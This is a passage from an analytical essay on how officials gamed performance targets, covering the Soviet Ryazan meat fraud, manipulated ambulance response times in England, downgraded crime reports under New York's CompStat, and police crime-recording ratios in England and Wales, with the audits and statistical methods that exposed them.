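The third method was to sell the same meat repeatedly on paper, which needed no actual meat. Ryazan's officials used a rule that let a province that beat its plan leave half the surplus for its own population. In the records, a farm delivered cattle to the state buying office, which sold them to the rural shops, which sold them back to a farm, which delivered them again. Aristov told the Ryazan committee that nobody in the villages had bought a single kilogram. Overstating output also increased the amount a province could sell locally. Ryazan's plan was about 50,000 tons,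 so a true report of 60,000 would have released 5,000 tons for local sale, while a false report of 150,000 released 50,000.

In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked for a district buying office, wrote to Khrushchev about one such operation and asked, "Where is the meat?" In three or four days the village shops had recorded sales of more than a million rubles and a profit of over 160,000.

The farms paid for that profit each time the meat that existed only on paper circulated, and they also paid high prices for the real meat they bought elsewhere. Harrison quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk's figures for 1 October 1960, when Ryazan's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and debts of 350.2 million. They expected income of 491 million rubles that year and costs of 1,040 million, including repayments. On many farms, people stopped coming to work because the farms had no money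 to pay them.

Farms also slaughtered animals that they needed for breeding and milk, and sometimes horses. This produced real meat but reduced what the farms could supply in later years. For example, a farm with 100 cows that bear 80 calves a year can slaughter 80 animals every year indefinitely if it keeps 20 calves to replace 20 old cows. To double that number for one year, it has to slaughter all 80 calves and 80 of the cows. The next year the remaining 20 cows bear 16 calves, so the farm can slaughter only 16 animals without shrinking the herd further. Larionov's deputy warned him that handing over young cattle would destroy the province's reserves. Larionov replied that they had to fulfil the plan no matter what because they had given their word.

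### How the fraud grew

Ryazan's officials had reported false figures before the meat target doubled. In June 1954, soon after Zenin took charge of agriculture, he told the party secretary of Ryazan city to add three days of July's output to the June figures because the province had missed its half-year plan. Several officials told investigators that cheating had begun in about 1954, mostly over milk, and one thought it had got out of hand in 1956. They had good reason to blame Zenin, who was already in disgrace, and nobody investigated the earlier years. If they were right, Khrushchev chose Ryazan to triple its meat because of milk figures that were partly false.

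Ryazan's reported deliveries for 1959 show how suddenly the fraud grew. Larionov had planned to announce the first 51,000 tons in June but did so almost two months late. By 1 October the total was about 77,000 tons. Ryazan then reported another 26,300 tons in ten days, and on 13 October Larionov announced that it had doubled its plan. On 16 December he declared the full 150,000 tons. Almost half of the year's total was therefore reported in the 11 weeks after 1 October. A commission under Zenin ran this final stage, telephoning district officials before dawn and sometimes demanding hundreds of tons by the next morning.

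The sudden rise in the target, pledged in January, started the big fraud. The province was already far behind by August, when the new rule on thin cattle created a loophole that made the fraud larger. Zenin and a colleague then went to Moscow to have the limit raised. Cattle claimed under the rule made up about a fifth of the total Ryazan reported. Without them, its officials might have invented more receipts or admitted defeat. Investigators heard that the false receipts went back much further.

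### Kirov and Tula

Other provinces quickly copied Ryazan's pledge. By 1960 Tula and Kostroma had promised three times their meat plans and Gorky 2.6 times. In Kirov, which had competed with Ryazan throughout 1959, the party chief Aleksandr Pcheliakov raised the 1960 pledge from 130,000 to 180,000 tons without consulting anyone. A colleague said the province would have missed the pledge even if it had slaughtered every animal. Pcheliakov later said he had found it hard to restrain himself when he saw what the others were promising.

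Leaders also got pledges accepted by relying on officials' tendency to copy one another. A district secretary described a meeting in October 1959 at which Larionov asked his secretaries, one after another, whether they would meet the final target. He had persuaded two of them beforehand and called on them early. After they promised, nobody refused. In Granovetter's terms, the two had a threshold of zero, meaning they would pledge even if nobody else had.

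Provinces were much less uniform in copying the fraud, and Kirov offers the best comparison.

| Meat in 1959, tons | Ryazan | Kirov |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over to the state | 100,600 | 97,000 |
| Of which bought in | 39,500 | 37,000 |
| Counted but kept on farms | 31,200 | 3,100 |
| Receipts for meat that did not exist | 16,800 | under 1,000 |

The two provinces bought in almost the same amount, which was legal and carried little risk, but Ryazan claimed about 12 times as much in the two riskier categories. Gorlizki attributes the difference to trust. Larionov promoted and protected his district secretaries, and 15 of the 18 he relied on most in 1956 were still in their posts in 1960. Five of his closest allies ran the districts with the most false receipts, which together issued more than a third of the official total. Pcheliakov bullied his secretaries and replaced about as many of them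 every few years as there were districts. Secretaries who expected to be dismissed soon would not risk issuing false receipts for him.

A comparison of two provinces can't prove this, and Kirov may have felt less pressure in 1959, before Pcheliakov adopted his most unrealistic targets. Poor detection is unlikely to explain why large lies were rare in Kirov. People there sent 5,281 complaints to Moscow in 1960, many of them about Pcheliakov, and investigators found false reporting of some kind in 19 of the province's 28 districts that year. The combination of common small lies and rare large ones fits Harrison's view that a large fraud needed partners.

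Tula province made the same promise but did not lie much about the result. It pledged 147,000 tons for 1960 and delivered 62,500. According to Kometchikov, official records show false reports of no more than a few hundred tons. Tula is weaker evidence than Kirov, because its year ended after the Ryazan fraud had begun to come out, when inventing 80,000 tons would have been reckless. But the pledge did damage even without much fraud. Officials banned meat sales at many markets so that farmers would sell to the state. They also used up the shops' supplies for the last quarter early, because they expected huge deliveries by the end of the year. Meat disappeared from the shops in October. People travelled to Moscow for food, and meat at the market cost 25–27 rubles a kilogram, about a fortieth of a typical monthly wage.

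### The exposure

Officials in Moscow had several chances to stop the fraud early. In the spring of 1959 inspectors from the agriculture ministry found deception on 11 Ryazan state farms. Larionov, Zenin and another secretary went to Moscow, and the investigation ended. In October a senior statistician wondered how 26,000 tons had appeared in under ten days and sent two officials to find out, but Larionov had them recalled. An informant's letter reached Aristov's office and then went to Ryazan for checking, where about 60 local people signed a reply calling it slander. Evtiukhin withdrew his complaint after his district chief arranged a meeting where 13 speakers denounced him as a drunkard and a degenerate.

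By the summer of 1960 there were too many leaks to suppress. According to Gorlizki, Moscow began to arrange Larionov's removal in mid-September, and he killed himself on 22 September, the day before he was due to be removed. Harrison writes that Larionov shot himself and places his death after the public scandal of January 1961. The September date is much more likely, because Kometchikov also links the suicide to the news of Larionov's dismissal, and the record of Aristov's speech on 6 January includes a remark by K. N. Grishin, who had already replaced Larionov.

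The target had doubled in four days and the false reports had multiplied in one year, but it took about 20 months to get from the first inspection to the public scandal. Even then the official account was false. Aristov told the Ryazan committee that their province had honestly doubled its meat plan, and called this heroic. A month earlier he had attended a meeting where Dmitry Polyansky, a member of the party's ruling Presidium, said that there had been no second plan, "let alone a third".

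The party expelled five Ryazan officials, but nobody in the province went on trial. Across the farming provinces of central and northern Russia, ten party chiefs lost their posts in 1960 and 1961, for various failings. The Tula chief became ambassador to Mongolia. In January 1961 Khrushchev told the Central Committee that the real deception lay in making promises that could not be kept, but he did not mention who had asked Ryazan for its promises. In May the government made false reporting punishable by up to three years in prison. The leaders who removed Khrushchev in October 1964 included Ryazan among their charges against him.

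## Ambulance response targets in England, Wales and Scotland

Ryazan and Kirov made similar promises to the same leaders, but their own party chiefs ran them differently. Britain's ambulance services in the early 2000s had almost the same measure, but their governments set very different penalties for missing it. Every service was supposed to reach 75% of category A calls, emergencies that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The deadline for meeting this target was 2001 in England and Wales, 2005 in Northern Ireland and 2007–08 in Scotland.

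The case for speed came from cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping and the patient soon dies unless someone restarts it. In a study of Scottish cases from the 1990s, 6% of patients survived to leave hospital. An estimated 8% would have survived if help had come within eight minutes, and 10% if it had come within five. English officials claimed that meeting the target could save up to 1,800 people a year. But survival falls with every minute of delay, with no threshold at eight minutes. Cardiac arrests also make up less than 5% of an ambulance service's work, according to *Prioritizing novel and existing ambulance performance measures through expert and lay consensus*.

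In 2001 the government began to give each National Health Service (NHS) trust in England, the local body that runs hospitals or ambulances, a published rating of zero to three stars. It rated ambulance trusts from 2002 and dropped the system after 2005. By the last year, a trust that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time got six penalty points, enough for a zero rating. A trust that reached 65% to 74% got two.

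In England, ministers named zero-rated trusts as failing, and the trusts' chief executives risked dismissal. In the first year the health secretary called the 12 zero-rated hospitals the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. When the ambulance service in Wales missed its target, the government lowered it, to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005.

### Response times with and without ratings

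Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, treated the difference as a natural experiment. The table shows the share of category A calls that each service reached within eight minutes. The English figures come from an official bulletin, *Ambulance Services England 2007-08* (2008), and most of the others from the Wales Audit Office's *Ambulance Services in Wales* (2006).

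| | 2001–02 | 2004–05 | 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 70.7% | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Wales | 51.4% | 57.7% | 57% |
| Scotland | no figure | under 60% | 58.5% |

Under the English rules, Wales and Scotland would both have received zero stars. Wales is the fairer comparison because Scotland's deadline was still two years away.

The English target existed for years before the ratings but had little effect. In 2000–01, the year of the deadline, only three of 32 trusts met it. The next year 13 of 31 did, and the number then rose to 17, 22 and 26. The worst trust reached 42% of calls in time in 2000–01, 57% a year later and 67% the year after that.

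Trusts improved much less where the ratings put less pressure on them. Less urgent calls had no eight-minute target. Only one trust a year reached 75% of these calls within eight minutes, and the worst trust's share fell from 35% to 27%. A slower standard for the same calls had a small weight in the ratings. The number of trusts that met it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 two years later, and to seven after it no longer counted toward the ratings.

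This is good evidence that managers responded to the penalties, but the timing doesn't fit Bevan and Hamblin's account well. England's lead over Wales was 19.3 points in 2001–02 and 18.5 points in 2004–05, so Wales improved slightly more than England over those three years. If the ratings widened the gap, they did so by the end of 2001–02, which Bevan and Hamblin count as the first rated year. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) instead dates the target's inclusion in the ambulance ratings from 2002–03. The original deadline had also just passed, and from April 2001 all English services had to sort their calls by urgency. The ratings, the deadline and the sorting requirement could each have raised the figures. However, the last few points before 75% are probably harder to gain than the first few above 50%, so simple subtraction probably understates England's later progress.

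The Wales Audit Office blamed weak management for the Welsh results. Some rosters were eight years old, with more crews than necessary overall and too few at busy times. London's ambulance service had also performed poorly, and raised its figure from 40% to 75.1% with better planning and management. A lack of money does not explain the Welsh results, since the Audit Office found that the service's income had risen by 73% in five years and that it was relatively well resourced. Nor do definitions, since the English rules would have changed the number of category A calls in the Audit Office's sample by only 0.6%.

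### What gaming does to the response times

In August 2002, BBC News' *Ambulances 'fiddling response times'* reported on a leaked document in which the head of the Staffordshire ambulance service alleged that some trusts started the clock up to three minutes late. The Commission for Health Improvement, the health inspectorate for England, began routine inspections of ambulance trusts that month. It found many response times that were too good to be true, but according to The Independent's *Ambulance trusts 'give false 999 figures'*, it could not at first tell whether staff were cheating or just had poor recording systems.

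By September 2003, inspectors had found that ambulance trusts were altering response times. Public Finance's *Ambulance trusts fudge response data* (2003) reported that a third of the trusts inspected had done so, which improved their recorded performance by 2–6%. Bevan and Hamblin, whose paper draws on Hamblin's analysis for the Commission, also put the share at around a third. Staff had manually "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to less than eight.

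The inspectors found the alterations by counting calls at each response time. Researchers found New York's marked-up exams in a similar way, by looking for scores bunched at a pass line. Suppose a trust receives 1,000 category A calls and actually reaches 700 of them within eight minutes. The table shows what it would record if it reported honestly and under three kinds of gaming. In the first, staff alter 50 of the times between eight and nine minutes. In the second, they start every clock a minute late. In the third, they later move 50 calls that took between eight and nine minutes into a less urgent category.

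| Recorded time, minutes | Honest | Times altered | Clock a minute late | Calls reclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 400 | 400 | 510 | 400 |
| 5 to 6 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 110 |
| 6 to 7 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 7 to 8 | 90 | **140** | 80 | 90 |
| 8 to 9 | 80 | **30** | 70 | **30** |
| 9 to 10 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Over 10 | 150 | 150 | 90 | 150 |
| Within 8 minutes | 70% | 75% | 78% | 74% |

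The number of accurately recorded response times declines smoothly after five minutes. Altering the times produces a spike just before eight minutes and a gap just after. Reclassifying calls produces the gap but no spike. Starting the clock late raises the score most and produces neither.

To check for a break, the Commission fitted a line to the counts between seven and eight minutes and used it to predict the number of calls in the following minute. In most of the trusts with a significant break, the actual number fell outside the predicted range. The method is better at detecting gaming than at measuring it, because the counts used to fit the line already include the altered calls. One trust had a spike at every whole minute, which the Commission attributed to staff rounding the times they recorded.

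Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to suit the response time, but the Commission found hard evidence of this only once. Trusts differed in which calls they considered life-threatening, with Category A making up fewer than 10% of emergency calls in some and more than 50% in others.

Only direct inspection revealed clocks that started late. In 2006, after whistleblowers at one trust contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, government auditors found misreporting at six of England's 31 trusts. Some had set their systems to start timing only after a detailed diagnosis, or had clocks that did not match. Others had reclassified calls according to how long the ambulance took. Public Finance's *Trusts misreported response times* (2006) notes that the Commission had caught at least three of the six altering times in 2002–03. Staffordshire, whose head had written the leaked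 report, was also among the six.

### How much of the improvement was real

Bevan and Hood argue that any system of targets assumes that the part of the work officials measure can stand for the whole, and that gaming stays acceptably low. They divide managers into "saints", who report their own failures; "honest triers", who neither advertise failures nor hide them; "reactive gamers", who share the government's aims but will game a target if they have a reason and a chance; and "rational maniacs", who do not share the aims and falsify data to hide what they are doing. Targets work as intended if most managers belong to the first two groups and stay there. Bevan and Hood doubt that they stay, since an honest trier who gets a bad rating while a gaming neighbour gets a good one has a reason to start gaming.

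They had too little evidence to say what share of managers belonged to each group, and blamed an "audit hole". Trusts supplied most of the data on which the government judged them, and nobody checked it systematically. In the studies they reviewed, which covered hospitals as well as ambulances, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures. They also believed that the ratings had increased the share of gamers, but had no earlier count for comparison.

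If a third of trusts each gained six points from altered response times, and all trusts were the same size, England's result was roughly two points too high. England's lead over Wales was much larger, at 17 points or more.

Starting the clock late could have raised the reported figures more. Wales published the share of calls it reached within nine and ten minutes as well as eight, so the effect of a late start there can be estimated. In 2005 and 2006, the monthly share of category A calls it reached within ten minutes never exceeded 72%. A service as slow as the Welsh one could therefore have started every clock two minutes late and still missed the 75% target. When English officials corrected for the six trusts caught in 2006, the national figure for 2005–06 fell only from 75.3% to 74.0%. So most of England's lead over Wales was probably real, although the correction put England below its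 target.

It is much harder to say whether patients benefited. Staff told the Commission that reaching and saving a patient in 8.01 minutes counted as a failure. Some trusts allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more people in time. England had no national measure of survival to compare with response times, and Bevan and Hamblin suggested counting how often crews restarted a patient's heart. If response times had improved but crews had not restarted more hearts, that would have cast doubt on the times. In Wales, a former interim chief executive claimed that the service's failings caused 500 deaths a year, but the Wales Audit Office left it to another inspectorate to test the claim.

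Hospitals, which the government rated in the same way, did have an independent check in the form of a national patient survey. Their target was to deal with emergency patients within four hours. In 2004–05 hospitals reported meeting it for 96% of patients, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been dealt with in that time, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but they had no reason to protect a hospital's star rating. Their answers suggest a real improvement, though a considerably smaller one than hospitals reported.

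### Pressure and the onset of gaming

The comparison between countries shows how pressure affected reported performance but not how it affected gaming, because nobody seems to have looked for spikes in Welsh or Scottish response times. The Wales Audit Office did not examine in detail how the Welsh service timed its calls, though it found enough odd records to have some doubts. If Wales had the same spikes as England despite being under little pressure, the star ratings are unlikely to have caused them.

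The date when gaming began in England is also uncertain. The first allegations and inspections came in 2002, the year of the first ambulance ratings, but the government had published each service's results since the late 1990s. Staff could have begun altering times to meet the March 2001 deadline, or earlier. Bevan and Hamblin give a single figure for the share of trusts involved, with no breakdown by year, so it is unclear whether gaming grew with the pressure or appeared when the ratings were introduced.

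The differences among English trusts fit the fixed-cost model fairly well. Although all faced the same ratings, about two-thirds showed no sign of altered times, while the rest altered many. An average trust had about 33,000 category A calls in 2001–02, so a gain of 2–6 points meant changing roughly two to five records a day. However, the test would have missed a trust that altered only a few a week. If the model is right, trusts should also have cheated most when they were just short of 65% or 75%, where a few points changed the rating. This could be tested with a list of the trusts that altered times and their true scores.

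Gaming also continued after the last rated year. Auditors found that control-room staff in Wiltshire had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The Commission had named Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and the trust had changed its leadership at least twice since. The model predicts this if the main obstacle to gaming is starting it. But the target was still in force, and the auditors thought managers' jobs still depended on it, so the pressure may not have fallen much.

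In April 2008 the government closed the timing loophole by starting the clock when a call reached the control room, before staff had established the caller's location or what was wrong. The national figure fell from 77.1% to 74.3% in a year, although trusts had spent the previous year preparing for the change. According to the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives (2012), 2011–12 was the first year in which every English trust met the target under the new rule.

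The National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011) found that trusts were sending more than one vehicle to a call and then standing down the surplus, and attributed this to both the target and the stricter new clock. Later reforms gave call handlers more time to assess calls that were unlikely to be life-threatening.

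## New York police crime figures since 1994

Precinct commanders in New York had no fixed target like the 75% set for English ambulance trusts, because their superiors compared each precinct's crime with the previous year's and wanted it to fall every time.

The New York police department began CompStat, short for "compare statistics", in 1994, when William Bratton was commissioner. Until then, headquarters had received crime figures three to six months late. Now staff compiled weekly, monthly and year-to-date figures for every precinct, and twice a week senior officers questioned commanders about them in front of their colleagues. Eli Silverman, a retired professor of criminal justice, and John Eterno, a former police captain who became a criminal justice professor, wrote a report for a lawsuit against the department. In *Expert Report of Eli B. Silverman, Ph.D. & John A. Eterno, Ph.D*,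 they say that the department often reassigned commanders whose performance it found inadequate.

The most important counts covered seven "index" crimes: murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny (more serious theft) and car theft. According to the department's figures, these crimes have fallen by almost 80% since 1990.

Comparing each year's crime figures with the previous year's creates a ratchet like the one Soviet factory directors faced. Suppose real crime in a precinct levels off at 1,000 index crimes a year, but the commander still wants to report a 5% drop every year. He has to hide 50 crimes in the first year, about 98 in the second and 226 in the fifth. If real crime were falling by 5% a year, he wouldn't need to hide any. On this reasoning, gaming should have been rare in the mid-1990s, when New York's crime was falling fast, and should have spread once the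 fall slowed.

### How police downgrade a crime

Downgrading means recording a crime as a less serious offence than the facts support. Theft is a felony when the stolen goods are worth more than $1,000, so an officer can turn a felony into a misdemeanour, a minor offence outside the index, by valuing the goods at $900. Some officers looked up prices on eBay. A victim may well overstate what an old laptop is worth, so an officer who lowers the value can defend the change, much as New York's teachers could defend an extra mark on a borderline answer.

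Other methods change the account of what happened. A burglary becomes criminal trespass if the report leaves out what the intruder took or meant to do. An officer who retired in 2008 described splitting a robbery into a larceny and an assault, both misdemeanours. Stolen property is recorded as lost, although the department's guide, as quoted by The Village Voice, tells officers to record a larceny when somebody leaves an item in a particular place and soon returns to find it gone. Allinson (2012), reviewing Eterno and Silverman's book *The Crime Numbers Game*, retells a retired detective's account of questioning a rape suspect and discovering six earlier rapes by the same man that police had recorded as lesser crimes, mostly trespass.

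Officers can also avoid writing a report by refusing to take a complaint or insisting that the victim come to the station to make it. A union official said in 2004 that the aim was to "make the victims feel like criminals" so that they would give up. Because a refused complaint produces no report, auditors cannot find it by rereading reports, as they can with a downgraded crime.

### What retired officers remembered

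For *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (2014), Eterno, Verma and Silverman emailed a questionnaire in March 2012 to 4,069 retired officers in a database that the department maintained, and 1,962 (48.2%) replied. Removing 45 people who had retired before 1981 and 147 who gave no usable retirement date left a sample of 1,770. The officers said whether they had personal knowledge of crime reports changed to make the numbers look better, and rated several kinds of pressure from management from 1 to 10.

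| | Retired 1981–93 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers in the sample | 484 | 415 | 871 |
| Knew of changed reports | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Knew of five or more instances | 15.4% | 13.4% | 28.5% |
| Pressure to reduce index crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Pressure to downgrade index crime | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to report accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

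The first eight years of CompStat made little difference to what officers knew. The rise from 30.3% to 34.5% could easily be chance, as could the small rise in pressure to downgrade. The big change came among officers who retired from 2002 onwards, when Michael Bloomberg was mayor and Raymond Kelly his police commissioner. Eterno and colleagues suggest that CompStat worked well at first but turned into a "culture of 'gaming numbers'" once real decreases became hard to sustain, as the ratchet predicts.

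The three groups, however, were remembering periods of very different length. Eterno and colleagues told everyone who had retired in 1994 or later to count only events from 1994 on. An officer who retired in 1996 therefore had about two years in which to learn of a changed report, and one who retired in 2010 had about 16. Suppose each officer had the same chance every year of first learning of one:

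- The 1994–2001 retirees had about four years on average, so 34.5% implies a chance of about 10% a year.
- The 2002–12 retirees had about 13 years, so 55.5% implies about 6% a year.
- The 1981–93 retirees answered for their whole careers. If those lasted 20 years, 30.3% implies less than 2% a year.

On these assumptions, manipulation rose sharply in 1994 and then eased off, nearly the opposite of what the percentages seem to show. The assumptions are crude. If some precincts cheated routinely and others never did, most officers who were going to find out would do so early. People who retired in the 1980s may also have forgotten a good deal. A step in 1994, a step in 2002 and a steady rise all fit the table about equally well, so comparing these eras can't show whether manipulation began suddenly or gradually.

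The pressure ratings are a little more useful because officers were rating a level instead of counting events over time. Pressure to reduce index crime rose by about one point from each group to the next, which looks gradual. Eterno and colleagues also found that each extra point of pressure to downgrade was associated with 36% higher odds of knowing about changed reports. That is weak evidence that pressure caused the changes, since the two questions are nearly the same and a retiree with a grudge might answer both the same way.

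Critics had attacked Eterno and Silverman's earlier survey, a 2008 survey of retired captains and more senior officers. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, complained that many of the captains might have been describing the same few incidents or repeating gossip, just as every editor at the New York Times would know about the reporter Jayson Blair's fabrications. It added that the captains' union had paid for the survey.

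The 2012 survey addresses some of this. It has a comparison group from before CompStat, and it asked about "personal knowledge", though Eterno and colleagues concede that some of that could be second-hand. They think the respondents were very unlikely to be describing the same events, because the respondents had worked in so many different units. Fuller, in *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?*, objects that the respondents chose to take part and may not resemble other retirees. They had also volunteered to help the department in emergencies, so they may have been fonder of it than most. The timing is more of a problem, because the invitations went out on 26 March 2012, less than three weeks after a newspaper published an embarrassing internal audit of one Brooklyn precinct.

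### The 81st Precinct and the 2013 review

The audit followed complaints by Adrian Schoolcraft, a patrol officer who had secretly recorded his supervisors in the 81st Precinct. At a roll call on 12 October 2009, a supervisor told officers not to take a robbery report if the victim wouldn't go to see the detectives. Later that month police officers took Schoolcraft from his home to a psychiatric hospital, which held him for six days. In June 2010 the department's own auditors confirmed nearly all of his allegations about crime reports, and found "a concerted effort to deliberately underreport crime in the 81st precinct". The department kept their report secret until a reporter obtained it.

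The 81st was one of 76 precincts, and the department's routine audits suggested that reporting in the rest was much more accurate. City Journal reports that auditors found 4.4% of reports misclassified in 2000 and 1.5% in 2009, by which time the number they checked each year had grown from 29,277 in 1999 to 47,510. The New York State Comptroller planned to check 25 precincts in 2000 but stopped after 17, having found no significant misreporting. Commanders also risked losing their posts for cheating, as happened in four of the 11 cases of deliberate misreporting that the department confirmed between 2002 and early 2010.

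So the error rate fell during the years when Eterno and colleagues think manipulation spread. Both could be true if officers shifted from downgrading reports to refusing to take them. Auditors who checked the recorded offence against the written account could also miss an altered account, though they interviewed victims again in suspicious cases.

In January 2011 Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors to review the audits. One died, and the other two, David Kelley and Sharon McCarthy, published their findings as the Crime Reporting Review Committee in July 2013. They called the audit programme "robust", according to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013). But they found that the department had not adjusted its annual totals for errors among minor offences, where downgraded felonies are recorded.

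Even a low error rate in classifying minor offences can leave many felonies uncounted, because minor offences are so numerous. Suppose police record 100,000 petty thefts and lost-property cases and 40,000 grand larcenies. If 2% of the minor cases should have been recorded as grand larcenies, the grand larceny count is 2,000 too low, or about 5%.

The committee applied the error rates from the audits to the whole city. Morganteen (2013) reports that this correction would have added more than 2,000 grand larcenies in 2009. It would also have added 619 felony assaults in 2009, just under 4% of the recorded number, and 782 in 2010. The correction also changed the trend.

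| Change from 2009 to 2010 | As reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | +4.8% | +5.4% |
| Felony assault | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Burglary | −4.3% | −4.0% |
| Grand larceny | −3.6% | −2.9% |

All four corrections made the crime trend look worse. If police had hidden the same share of crimes in both years, the corrections would have left the percentage changes the same, as in Nove's law of equal cheating. The hidden share must therefore have grown, by between 0.3 and 0.9 of a percentage point. If the hidden share of felony assaults had grown at the same pace every year since 1994, it would have reached about 14% by 2010, three times the committee's estimate. Either the growth was recent or the audit samples were too small to measure a single year's change.

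The committee examined the auditing system, not the complaints themselves, and could not compel evidence. The officers it interviewed denied feeling pressure to manipulate reports. Eterno told Morganteen that these officers came from only four precincts, which the department had picked. Even so, the committee wrote that serious errors kept recurring in certain precincts after supervisors had checked the reports, and that in the worst light those supervisors were "complicit in the downgrading".

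### Insurance claims and hospital records

The criminologist Franklin Zimring compared police figures for murder, robbery, burglary and car theft with independent evidence from health statistics, insurance claims and surveys of victims, and found that they moved closely together. He accepted that every force downgrades some crimes but thought New York did so too little to discredit its figures.

According to Allinson, Eterno and Silverman reply that the medical examiner, who counts murders, is not independent of the police. They also say that since 1999 detailed questioning and a compulsory return to the scene have discouraged victims of car theft from claiming on their insurance. It is hard to believe that murders were undercounted on the scale required, because that would mean concealing hundreds of killings a year. The deterrents to insurance claims might explain some of the fall in claims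 after 1999, but none of the fall before then. A bigger weakness in Zimring's case is that his four crimes leave out felony assault and grand larceny, where the committee later estimated that hundreds or thousands of crimes were missing.

For assault, Eterno and Silverman turned to hospitals.

| 1999 to 2006 | Change |
|---|---|
| Assaults recorded by police | down nearly 50% |
| Emergency-room visits for assault | up 90%, from 25,181 to 47,779 |
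| Emergency-room visits for assault with a firearm | up 129%, from 224 to 514 |
| Hospital admissions for assault injuries | up 15% |

The firearm figures look incomplete. New York had more than 600 murders in 1999, most of them shootings, and many more people survived being shot, so 224 visits can't be the citywide total. If hospitals were getting better at recording such cases, part of the increase isn't real. Emergency rooms also treat people whose attackers committed only a misdemeanour. Admissions are harder to dismiss because they involve worse injuries. If felony assaults had risen by 15%, as admissions did, police figures would have been missing more than half of them by 2006.

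Misdemeanour counts point the same way, though less strongly. City Journal argued that downgrading would have raised misdemeanour counts, which had also fallen. But figures the department released only after a lawsuit show that felony assaults fell by 42% between 2000 and 2009, while misdemeanour assaults fell by 9%. If the actual fall in felony assaults was also 9%, police would have been missing about 36% of them in 2009, nine times the committee's estimate. However, serious violence can fall faster than minor violence, and murder did fall steeply over the whole period. Burglaries fell by 41% while criminal trespasses rose by 70.7%, but the number of recorded trespasses depends heavily on how often officers look for them.

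### How much of the fall was real

Suppose police hid nothing in 1990, when there were 100 index crimes for every 20 they record now.

| Share of crimes hidden now | True number now | True fall since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80% |
| 5% | 21 | 79% |
| 20% | 25 | 75% |
| 50% | 40 | 60% |

Gaming on the scale the committee estimated would account for about one percentage point of the 80% fall in recorded crime. Even if police now hid half of index crimes, which nobody has shown, most of the fall would be real. Eterno and Silverman agree that serious crime has fallen very substantially and dispute only the extent. The size of the fall in later years is less certain. Recorded crime had fallen by about 60% by 2001, and it then halved, from 40% to 20% of its starting level. If police hid nothing in 2001 and 20% of crimes by the end, the true fall over those years was 37.5%. But commanders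 answered for year-to-year changes of a few per cent, and at that scale the committee's correction nearly doubled the rise in felony assaults.

City Journal (2014) argued that a faked decline should have stalled or reversed when Kelly left, but felonies fell by another 4% in 2014. That is a good test only if the new commissioner ended the gaming, but CompStat continued, and in 2015 the department charged 19 officers in the 40th Precinct with under-reporting crime. A change of precinct commander is a more direct test. In the 50th Precinct, crime fell by 26% over three years and then rose by 11% in the first ten weeks after the commander left. Some of his officers told Newsday that they doubted his crime classifications and that he reviewed complaints two or three times to see whether he could downgrade them. Ten weeks in one precinct is a small sample, and crime may have been rising anyway.

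Three in ten of those who retired before 1994 knew of changed reports, so the department did not switch from honest to dishonest counting that year. CompStat may still have caused a smaller sudden rise in dishonest counting, but the department did not begin routine audits until 1999, so there is no error rate from before the change or from its first five years. The pressure ratings and the ratchet both suggest that gaming grew slowly across the city, while the 50th Precinct's figures, if its officers were right, suggest that it could start or stop with a single commander.

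## Crime recording in England and Wales

England and Wales have a better independent check on police crime figures than New York, where critics had to rely on hospital records and the memories of retired officers. Since 1981, interviewers for what is now called the Crime Survey for England and Wales have asked a large sample of households, as many as 35,000 in recent years, which crimes their members suffered in the past 12 months, whether or not the police recorded them. Respondents gain nothing by making the police look good or bad.

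Interviewers also ask whether the police came to know about each crime, so statisticians can compare the number of crimes victims say the police heard about with the number the police recorded. If the survey implies that the police heard about a million thefts and assaults, and they recorded 800,000, the ratio of recorded crimes to crimes they heard about is 0.8. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) compares only offences that both sources cover, and leaves out fraud because victims report so little of it.

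The trend in the ratio of police-recorded crime to survey crime is more reliable than its level. Police figures include crimes against children and businesses, which the survey omits, so a police service that records crime honestly should have a ratio somewhat above 1. The level also depends on which offences statisticians compare. On the ONS's current definitions, police recorded 3.2 million crimes in the year to March 2003 against 4.1 million in the survey, a ratio of 0.78, while older versions put it nearer 0.9.

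### A slide and two jumps

In April 2002 police forces adopted the National Crime Recording Standard, which required officers to record a crime if the victim's account probably amounted to one and no credible evidence contradicted it. Many officers resented losing their discretion. The figures in the table come from *Crime is up* (2018), by the Police Foundation, a policing think tank, and *Crime-recording* (2014), by HMIC, the police inspectorate.

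| Period | Crimes recorded for every 10 that police heard about | Checks on recording |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–99 | 5 to 6 | no national standard |
| 2003–04 | about 9 | new standard, external audits |
| 2012–13 | about 7 | no regular external audits since 2007 |
| 2013–14 | about 8 | inspectorate begins to audit every force |
| 2016–17 | over 12 | rolling inspections |

The ratio fell by about two percentage points a year between 2003–04 and 2012–13, then rose by 11 in a single year. The ratio is national, because the survey is too small to give one for each of the 43 forces. If some forces had stopped recording crimes properly within months, but in different years, the national ratio could still have fallen gradually.

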